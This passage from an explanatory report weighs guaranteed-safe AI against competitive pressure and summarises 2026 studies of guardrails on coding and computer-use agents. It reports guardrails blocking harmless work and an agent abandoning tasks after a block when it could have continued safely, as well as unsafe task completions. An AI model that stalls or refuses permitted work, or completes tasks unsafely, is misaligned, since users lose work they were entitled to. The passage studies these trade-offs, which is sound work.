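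### Competitive pressure

An unguarded system may also outcompete a guarded one. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one approach among several, but rejects the idea of using AI only to write verified software instead of building general AI. Such software would be uncompetitive because it would not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Restricting AI to answering questions would not last either, since a user can repeatedly ask for the best next action and carry it out.

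Dalrymple and colleagues accept that developers have an incentive to ignore expensive safety measures. They answer that developers can reuse specifications and verification methods, so each new system costs less to verify. Reuse spreads the cost of writing models and proofs across systems, but false rejections continue for as long as each system runs.

The reply to critics accepts a narrower scope for guaranteed safe AI, describing it as unpromising for chatbots and less suitable where much depends on individual people's actions, but well suited to power grids and supply chains. Many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, but they would not satisfy a customer who wants one general assistant and might choose a product without the guard.

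*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent under strict definitions of those terms. A safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one assumed to be safe, and a generally intelligent system always matches or exceeds human ability. This last requirement limits the result's practical relevance, because a system that does worse than people on a few problems could still compete commercially.

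### How useful agents remain under a guard

Two tests from 2026 measured how guardrails affect agents' work. Neither of the guardrails tested computes a bound on the chance of harm. A guardrail that refused every action that is dangerous under at least one plausible theory would probably block more harmless work than these do.

*AgentGuard* (2026) adds 15 learned guardrails to a coding agent. Reviewers compared runs with and without them and found 129 in which the guardrails prevented an abnormal action. The agent finished all the harmless work in 100 of these runs but lost some of it in the other 29. In another 32 runs, the guardrails only did harm: 25 lost harmless work, 6 introduced abnormal behaviour and 1 did both. In total, the agent lost harmless work in 55 runs, mainly because it gave up after a block when it could have continued safely.

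*OSGuard* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 62.2 per cent of the tasks safely and the rest unsafely. The best guardrail judged 79.9 per cent of individual actions correctly in a separate test, but it reduced unsafe completions only modestly and did not change the share of tasks completed safely. Its net effect was to leave unfinished some tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed unsafely.
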